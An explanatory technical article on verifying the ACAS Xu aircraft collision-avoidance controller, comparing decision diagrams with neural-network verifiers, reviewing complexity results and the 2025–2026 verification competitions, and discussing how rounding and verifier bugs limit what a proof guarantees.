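This condition contains a product, but it involves only 41 × 12 × 12 × 10 = 59,040 combinations of grid values, so a program can test each one and build the diagram from those that satisfy the condition. Multiplication is a much bigger obstacle for controllers that calculate with 32-bit numbers.

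### A finer grid or another aircraft

For a controller stored as a table, the number of rows is the more immediate limit. Someone has to calculate every row, and a program has to read every row to build the diagram. Small changes to the design of ACAS Xu would add a great many rows:

| Change to the grid | States per previous advisory |
| --- | --- |
| None | 89.8 million |
| One more variable with 12 values | 1.08 billion |
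| Twice as many values for each of the six variables | 5.7 billion |
| Ten times as many values for each variable | 89.8 trillion |
| A second intruder with its own distance, direction, heading, speed and τ | 672 trillion |

Doubling the number of values would increase each table from 944 MB to about 60 GB, which is still manageable. With a second intruder, a program reading ten million rows per second would need about two years per table.

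As the grid gets finer, the diagram would probably grow more slowly than the table, so the table is likely to become unmanageable first. If the advisories form large regions with smooth boundaries, extra grid points add detail to the diagram only near those boundaries. Doubling the number of grid points along each of six dimensions multiplies the total number of states by 64, but the number along a boundary by only about 32. Merging identical parts of the diagram could reduce its growth further.

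Controllers in other forms may not need a table. Bryant built binary decision diagrams for a 64-bit arithmetic unit from its circuit, and BDD4BNN builds them from a neural network's weights.

### Why images are out of reach

A greyscale image with 28 × 28 pixels and 8 bits per pixel has 6,272 bits, so there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. The number of possible inputs is only part of the problem. Bryant's arithmetic unit also had far too many to list, but a diagram for addition needs to record only the carry from one column to the next.

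A binary decision diagram for a neural network that classifies images can become too large to store. Each neuron in the first layer computes its own weighted sum of the pixels, so halfway through the image the diagram may need a separate node for every combination of partial sums. With 50 neurons and 100 possible sums for each, there could in principle be 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. A pixel order that keeps the diagram small for one neuron may make it large for the others.

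In practice, the limit comes early: BDD4BNN already failed on a network with 64 black-and-white pixels.

### Making diagrams smaller

One remedy is to let the diagram return anything for bit patterns that never occur. For example, an exact diagram for "τ has one of its two highest values" needs three nodes because it has to exclude the six unused patterns of τ. Without that requirement, one node is enough, because the highest bit is 1 for the two highest values and 0 for the other eight.

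Chakraborty and colleagues do this automatically with restrict, an operation developed by Coudert and Madre. Given a diagram and a set of inputs that matter, restrict merges nodes that agree on all of those inputs. Schubert and Höller's incremental search also ignores the other inputs.

Another remedy is to replace the bits with more useful tests. In a predicate decision diagram, each node tests a condition such as "the distance is above 5,000 feet", as in a decision tree. Unlike a tree, the diagram merges identical parts. Chakraborty and colleagues build one in five steps:

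1. They train a decision tree that reproduces the controller's table exactly.
2. They treat each different test in the tree as a bit and convert the tree into a BDD over these bits.
3. They reorder the tests to make the diagram smaller.
4. They remove impossible branches. If x is greater than 2, for example, a later test of whether x is greater than 0 can only succeed.
5. They apply restrict, so that only the states in the original table matter.

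On a standard set of controllers, the resulting diagrams were on average 77 percent smaller than ordinary BDDs, and the decision trees were 73 percent smaller. In half of the cases, the new diagrams were at least as small as the trees. Chakraborty and colleagues describe reordering the ordinary BDDs but don't mention applying restrict to them, so part of the new diagrams' advantage over ordinary BDDs may come from restrict.

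For ACAS Xu, these diagrams would have disadvantages too. There are up to 147 thresholds between neighbouring grid values, compared with thirty bits, so a single decision could take more tests. Verification also needs an extra step, because intersecting a controller with a property may leave only impossible paths, which the program has to remove before it can report a violation. The method also still has to read the whole table, because the decision tree learns from it.

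Chakraborty and colleagues mention more flexible diagrams that arrange the variables in a tree instead of a single sequence. For some functions, these diagrams can be exponentially smaller.

### Why verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete

Neural-network verifiers have an exponential worst case even when the network has few inputs. Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network. They show that it is as hard as any other problem in NP by translating 3-SAT into it.

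A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The translation works as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. "Not c" becomes 1 − c.
3. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).
4. The output is the sum of all the clauses' values.

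If all three terms are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and y = 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one term is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y = 1. The network's output equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach this number could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

The inputs are real numbers, so the translation also has to exclude values such as 0.5. For each input x, Katz and colleagues add the expression

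ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

where ε is a very small positive number, and require it to be between 0 and ε. This doesn't work as printed, because the expression is 0 when x is 0.5. A simple repair is to require that

ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) = ½.

The left side is the distance between x and ½, so the only solutions in the interval from 0 to 1 are its two end points. The theorem still holds.

The 2025 verification competition included a benchmark based on the same idea, with 100 random 3-SAT formulas of up to 100 variables each, translated into networks with one hidden layer. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100, but PyRAT and nnenum proved unsatisfiability for only 9 of the 50 formulas that have no solution. Dedicated SAT solvers handle random formulas of this size easily, so the translation can hide structure that a solver needs.

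### Binarized networks

Limiting a network's weights and outputs to two values, as in a binarized neural network (BNN), doesn't remove the exponential worst case. Goyal and Dutta (2026) use a similar translation in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, with 1 for true and −1 for false. Each clause becomes a neuron. For "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", the neuron computes the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2, which is −1 only if all three inputs are false. Another neuron adds the outputs for all m clauses and subtracts m − 1, so the result is positive only if every clause is true. Deciding whether any input makes a BNN output 1 is therefore NP-complete.

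Goyal and Dutta also study images in which a rectangle covers some of the pixels. If each covered pixel can have a different value, deciding whether the rectangle can change the network's answer is NP-complete. Their proof uses a rectangle that covers the entire image, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for small rectangles. For k covered pixels and N neurons in the first layer, the possible values fall into at most about Nᵏ regions, each with a single answer, which is polynomial in N for a fixed k but grows quickly with k.

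If all the covered pixels have the same colour c, the problem is much easier. For a given position of the rectangle, each first-layer neuron computes a linear function of c and then takes its sign, so its output changes at most once as c increases. The outputs of later layers can't change at any other colours. A program only needs to test the colours where a first-layer neuron changes and one colour in each interval between them.

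(Goyal and Dutta's algorithm tests only the colours where a neuron changes and one colour below the lowest. A neuron whose input falls as c rises still outputs 1 at the exact point of change, so this can miss a wrong answer just above that point. The additional tests fix this, and the time remains polynomial.)

In a 28 × 28 image, a 5 × 5 rectangle has 576 possible positions. With 50 neurons in the first layer, each position needs at most 101 runs of the network, so checking them all takes at most about 58,000 runs. A computer can do this quickly, even though a decision diagram for all possible images would be too large to build.

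### Undecided neurons and wide regions

Katz and colleagues gave five general-purpose solvers four hours for each of eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks. Z3 and CVC4 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Gurobi was quick when it didn't need to split the problem into cases, but ran out of time whenever it did.

The results for Reluplex show the same pattern. All the ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLU units, yet the time per network varied enormously:

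| Property | Average time per network | Average number of splits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4: narrow ranges of distance and direction, fixed heading | 297 s | 570 |
| 1: any direction and heading (41 completed proofs) | 9,622 s | 37,131 |
| 6: wide ranges of distance and direction | 180,288 s | 548,496 |

Network size can't explain a 600-fold difference between networks of the same size. A wider region gives looser bounds, which leave more neurons undecided.

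A second experiment kept the network fixed and varied only the width of the region. Katz and colleagues chose points in the input space of one network and asked whether its advisory stayed the same when each input changed by up to δ. These are the results for three of the five points:

| δ | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | proved, 57 s | proved, 1 s | proved, 6 s |
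| 0.025 | proved, 609 s | proved, 53 s | proved, 221 s |
| 0.05 | violated, 24 s | proved, 99 s | proved, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | violated, 239 s | proved, 436 s | proved, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | violated, 135 s | proved, 863 s | proved, 14,560 s |

For point 5, making the region ten times wider in each direction made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. For point 1, the slowest query was a proof in a fairly small region, because a proof has to cover every case, while a search for violations can stop at the first one.

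It is also possible to make a query harder without changing what the network computes. Suppose a unit's input s always lies between 2 and 3, so its ReLU simply passes s on. The expression

2.5 + ReLU(s − 2.5) − ReLU(2.5 − s)

gives the same result, but the signs of both new units are now undecided. A tool called ReluSplitter makes changes of this kind. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 78 percent of the ReluSplitter benchmark, PyRAT 35 percent and nnenum 11 percent.

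### The 2025 competition

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew, so the organisers evaluated seven tools. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each of which needed votes from at least half of the participants, and the extended track had nine. The 2024 competition had 12 regular and eight extended benchmarks, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024).

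Teams chose among three types of cloud computer that cost the same to rent. They earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, with no bonus for speed. The time limits for each benchmark could total at most six hours, which left 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries.

α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum solved all 186. PyRAT solved 185, CORA 183 and NNV 110. The seventh tool, SobolBox, gave 161 correct answers, but it relies on sampling, so its positive answers aren't proofs. Four verifiers proved all 139 true properties, one fewer than in 2026. ACAS Xu no longer does much to separate the best tools.

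The difference from 2017 is enormous. Reluplex took 394,517 seconds for its 41 proofs of property 1. If the competition numbered its queries by property and then by network, the times compare as follows:

| Property | Reluplex (2017) | nnenum (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, per network | 9,622 s on average, 4 timeouts | typically 1 to 3 s, just over 60 s on some |
| 5 | 19,355 s | 1.9 s |
| 6 | 180,288 s | 4.7 s |
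| 7 | timeout | 32.7 s |
| 8 | 40,102 s | 1.2 s |
| 9 | 99,634 s | 2.9 s |
| 10 | 19,944 s | 1.5 s |

The times for nnenum include about 0.9 seconds to start the program. On properties 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, nnenum was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. Some of the improvement may come from hardware, since nnenum ran on 64 virtual processors, but the extra processors would explain a factor of 64 at most, even if nnenum had fully used all of them and Reluplex had used only one.

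The competition also shows how poorly the size of a network predicts the difficulty of a query. These are the results for α,β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

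The largest network has about 1,900 times as many parameters as the transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved every query about it. Some of these queries allowed only one pixel to change, which probably left most neurons fixed as either active or inactive.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the benchmark excludes easy queries from the transformer and CIFAR-100 sets, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Still, a verifier can handle a very large network if the input region is small enough, though this doesn't show that it could prove a property for all possible images.

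### Which method suits which controller

The limits below are approximate, since they depend on the controller and the computer as well as on the method.

| Controller | Inputs | Suitable method | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | Discrete, up to a few billion states | BDD, or a loop through the table for a few simple properties | Calculating and reading every row |
| Table that allows several actions per state | Discrete | Decision tree or predicate decision diagram | Calculating and reading every row |
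| Rules or a logic circuit | Discrete, possibly more than a hundred bits | BDD | Functions without a good bit order, such as multiplication |
| Binarized network, exact counts | A few dozen bits, or small changes to one larger input | Conversion to a BDD | Wide layers and many changed bits |
| Binarized network, one yes-or-no question | Discrete, possibly hundreds of bits | SAT solver | Number of cases to search |
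| ReLU network with a rounding step | A few real-valued inputs | Run the network once per grid cell, then treat it as a table | Number of cells |
| Small ReLU network | A few real-valued inputs with wide ranges | Neural-network verifier | Undecided neurons |
| Large image network | Small changes to one image | Neural-network verifier | Size of the changes |
| Large image network | All possible images | Neither | Both the diagram and the search become too large |

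## How far can a result called exact or verified be trusted?

A proof about a controller applies to a description of it, such as a table of grid states or a formula over real numbers. The aircraft, however, runs a program that receives imperfect measurements and rounds its numbers. The value of the proof depends on how well the description matches that program and on whether the verification software worked correctly.

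### From grid states to measured states

Let r be the rounding rule, which takes a measured state x to the nearest grid state r(x), and let T be the table. The controller's advisory is then T(r(x)). Suppose a property covers a region X of measured states and accepts the advisories in Y. The controller has the property if

T(g) ∈ Y for every grid state g in r(X),

where r(X) contains every grid state that some measurement in X rounds to.

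A check limited to the grid states inside X can therefore miss violations, as the distance range of property 5 showed. Any counterexample it finds is real, because a grid state inside X is a possible measurement. But a proof holds for measured states only if the check also included the neighbours outside X.

Property 5 has the same problem with the direction θ, which it limits to between 0.2 and 0.4 radians. If the 39 grid values of θ are evenly spaced from −π to π, the nearby ones are 0.165, 0.331 and 0.496. Only 0.331 is inside the range, but measurements between 0.2 and 0.248, about a quarter of the range, round to 0.165. A check of the grid states inside the range would not cover those measurements.

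An engineer can fix this by rounding the limits first and then building the condition's diagram from the rounded limits. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so measurements between l and u can only round to grid values between r(l) and r(u).

The angle range in Property 11, the rule about a slower intruder behind the ownship, runs from −3.1416 to −3.1316, a width of 0.01 radians. A range this narrow can easily contain no grid value, and the property would then hold for any table. If the grid starts at −π, the range contains that value, and every measured angle in the range rounds to it. The proof then also covers directions up to 0.083 radians from −π, about eight times the width of the range.

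The results for property 5 suggest that the grid starts at or very near −π. That property limits the intruder's heading ψ to a range of 0.005 radians next to −π, and it fails on two tables, so the range must contain at least one state. θ also has 39 grid values, so they are probably the same as ψ's. This assumes that Boniol and colleagues didn't widen the range for ψ.

Rounding a limit can change which states a property covers. Katz and colleagues give −3.141592 as the lower limit of ψ in property 5, which is slightly higher than −π (about −3.14159265). A program that applied the printed limit strictly would exclude a grid value stored as −3.14159265. The limit of −3.1416 in property 11 avoids this problem. Publishing the number of grid states that each property covers would reveal such mistakes.

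Property 11 also compares the two speeds. Rounding can make a slower intruder look faster than the ownship if the two speeds use different grids, but not if they use the same grid and the same rule for ties. For example, if the ownship's grid has values at 100 and 200 feet per second and the intruder's has values at 50 and 150, an ownship speed of 140 rounds to 100, while an intruder speed of 130 rounds to 150.

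### Is there anything between the grid points?

Katz and colleagues criticise an earlier method for neural networks that replaces the neighbourhood of an input with a finite set of points. They write that Reluplex, by contrast, can guarantee "that there are no irregularities hiding between the discrete points". This is a good objection to checking a network only at grid points, because the network's advisory can change between them, but it doesn't apply to a table controller that rounds every measurement to a grid state.

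Besides rounding, the system that Julian and colleagues describe chooses the advisory with the best weighted total score over several possible states. If "clear of conflict" scores best in every one of these states and no weight is negative, it also has the best total. A proof that the system gives one particular advisory therefore still holds with the weighted total, as long as the proof covers all of these states.

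A property that allows several advisories may not hold for the complete system even if it has been proved for the table. The earlier example with two intruders shows this if the two rows of scores instead describe two equally likely positions of one intruder. Weak left is best in one position and weak right in the other, but strong left has the best total, 7 against 10 for each of the weak turns. The table can therefore satisfy "never advise a strong turn" in both states while the complete system advises one. Properties 3, 4, 7 and 8 have this weakness because they all allow more than one advisory.

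Julian and colleagues also mention "online costs", which adjust the scores after the lookup. One makes the "clear of conflict" and weak-turn advisories less attractive after a strong turn, so that the system doesn't end an alert too early. The system may therefore issue a different advisory from the one that wins in the table. Boniol and colleagues describe a simpler process in which the lowest cost in the table determines the advisory. If the newer version of ACAS Xu still adjusts its scores in flight, the diagrams exactly reproduce only an intermediate step. Engineers could fix this by applying the adjustments before selecting the winning advisories, if the adjustments depend only on the state and the previous advisory.

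### Rounded arithmetic

Most programs store real numbers in floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits in single precision and sixteen in double precision. Every operation rounds its result, so the order of operations can change the answer. For example, starting from 100,000,000 in single precision, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

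Rounding can cause errors in the verifier's calculations. Katz and colleagues used floating point in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower and a large network can require millions of steps. Every 5,000 steps, the program measured the accumulated error and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't guarantee soundness, and one of Reluplex's ACAS Xu counterexamples turned out to be false.

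Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit floating-point errors. They found images that a complete verifier had certified as robust to small changes, but the running network misclassified a slightly changed version of each.

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The limits then contain the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues prove that the deployed network's output can still lie outside these limits, because the deployed network uses rounded arithmetic. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

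Such a network could have one unit that calculates the sum above, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000, and behave safely if the result is 1 and dangerously if it is 0. The result is always 1 in exact arithmetic, so a verifier that models the network in exact arithmetic would never check the dangerous case.

An ordinary ACAS Xu network contains no such trap, and rounding should matter mainly when two advisories have almost equal scores. Each unit adds about 50 products. In single precision, the standard error bound for such a sum is about three millionths of the products' combined absolute values, though later layers can magnify the error. An engineer could allow for this by requiring the correct advisory to win by more than the largest possible total error. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about the deployed network take much more computation than guarantees about the same network in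 exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the rounding problem for proofs based on how quickly a network's output can change.

Decision diagrams largely avoid floating-point rounding errors because they work with bits and the operations on them are exact. But the flight program still calculates distances and angles in floating point before it can look anything up. A measurement almost exactly halfway between two grid values could round either way, depending on the processor. A property check can allow for this by including both values.

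### Wrong answers in the competitions

The neural-network verification competition deducts 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it gives for a correct one, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than about 94 percent of the time. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

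In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one computer but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 10⁻⁶. The table gives the number of wrong answers in the regular track, including reported violations without a valid counterexample. The 2026 figures come from Ladner and colleagues.

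| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

The 2025 figures without tolerance are too low. On a set of 200 queries about image classifiers, NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 violations. These add up to 219, so the two tools must have received credit for opposite answers on at least 19 queries. With the tolerance, NNV has exactly 19 wrong answers. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain why it claimed so many proofs.

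SobolBox had an even larger conflict. On 1,080 queries about text classifiers, it received credit for 795 proofs and α,β-CROWN received credit for 647 violations, so the two tools gave opposite answers on at least 362 queries. SobolBox's developer describes its positive answers as unsound. Even after a penalty for 21 wrong answers, SobolBox scored twice as many points on this benchmark as NNV, which had no penalties.

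The 2026 rules are stricter about the input, which must satisfy the property's conditions exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise another tool's proof. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in such borderline cases depends on the software and hardware.

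A high penalty count in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that a tool produced many false proofs. On ACAS Xu, where 47 properties are false, the early prototype Agate received 46 penalties and no credit for any counterexample. It probably recognised the violations but failed to supply valid counterexamples. ACT gave three wrong answers on the same benchmark but received credit for 46 of the 47 violations, so at least two of its mistakes were false alarms about true properties. The only other tool with a wrong answer there was nnenum, with one.

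Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook University, came second overall with no recorded wrong answers. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code. The clean record is encouraging but doesn't prove that the tool is sound, because the organisers can only notice a false proof if another tool finds a counterexample.

### Hidden counterexamples

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks that contain known counterexamples. It trains each network to give wrong answers at a few chosen inputs and correct, stable answers almost everywhere else. Ordinary searches for counterexamples then tend to fail, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof it reports is false. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

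The 2025 competition included 50 queries of this kind. α,β-CROWN received credit for a counterexample to every one, while NeuralSAT claimed 12 proofs and CORA 18. Kaulen and colleagues recorded no errors on this benchmark without the tolerance. When they applied it, the total number of wrong answers rose by 12 for NeuralSAT and 18 for CORA, which suggests that the additional wrong answers were these proofs. α,β-CROWN's perfect score is less impressive because its own team proposed the benchmark.

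A verifier can also test itself without a known counterexample. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values stay within the limits it has calculated. A value outside these limits reveals a bug in the verifier, even if the property is true. But this test can miss errors that affect only a few inputs.

### Proofs that another program can check

A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check than a counterexample, unless the verifier also writes down its reasoning. For a ReLU network, this record can be a tree of cases. Take the earlier network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, and suppose that a verifier claims y can't exceed 1.5:

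- If x ≥ 0, then y = x. Since x ≤ 1, a violation would mean that 1.5 < y ≤ 1, which is impossible.
- If x < 0, then y = −x. Since x ≥ −1, a violation would again mean that 1.5 < y ≤ 1.

In a larger network, each case ends with a list of multipliers. Multiplying the inequalities by them and adding the results gives an impossible statement. A separate checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and repeat the arithmetic, which it can do with exact fractions. It can be much simpler than the verifier because it doesn't have to work out how to choose the cases.

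Checkable proofs protect against bugs in a verifier's search, but if they assume exact arithmetic, they don't cover rounding in the deployed network. Katz and colleagues named such proofs as future work in 2017. Katz has since worked on verifiers that produce them, as have the developers of NeuralSAT. The solver that Yang and colleagues built for binarized networks already writes proofs, and Ladner and colleagues say that the competition may eventually require them.

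BDD software can produce proofs too. Bryant's TBUDDY (2022), an extension of the BuDDy library, writes them in a form that a separate program can check. Boniol and colleagues instead used CUDD and compared the finished C code with the tables.

### What the comparison with the tables covers

This comparison includes every state in all five tables, about 449 million in total. It can reveal many mistakes, but not all:

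| Possible mistake | Would the comparison reveal it? |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong numbering of the states | Yes |
| Bug in CUDD that changes an advisory | Yes |
| Mistake in the translation to C | Yes |
| Same misreading of the table during construction and comparison | No |
| Mistake in rounding measurements to grid states | No |
| Compiler error on another processor | Only if repeated there |
| Mistake in a property check | No |

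One possible misreading of the tables is to break ties incorrectly. Julian and colleagues mention that in the tables of an earlier ACAS X version for airliners, the available actions had identical scores in many states. If this also happens in ACAS Xu, the advisory in those states depends on a tie-breaking rule. The construction and the comparison could both use the wrong rule and still agree.

The code for the FPGA, the configurable chip, also needs its own comparison with the table, because Boniol and colleagues had to adapt it to the chip. They report the adapted code's speed and use of the chip's resources, but no such comparison. At 1.408 microseconds per state, a full comparison for the table they used would take about two minutes. On the slowest board, it would take about eleven minutes, plus the time to supply the expected advisories.

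The property checks have less support than the code. Boniol and colleagues confirmed the ten failures in the original tables, but a bug in CUDD or a mistake in a condition could make a violated property appear to hold. A program could recheck the 41 results where a property is reported to hold, including the five for Property 11, by looping directly through the tables. At ten million rows per second, one pass through all five would take about 45 seconds.
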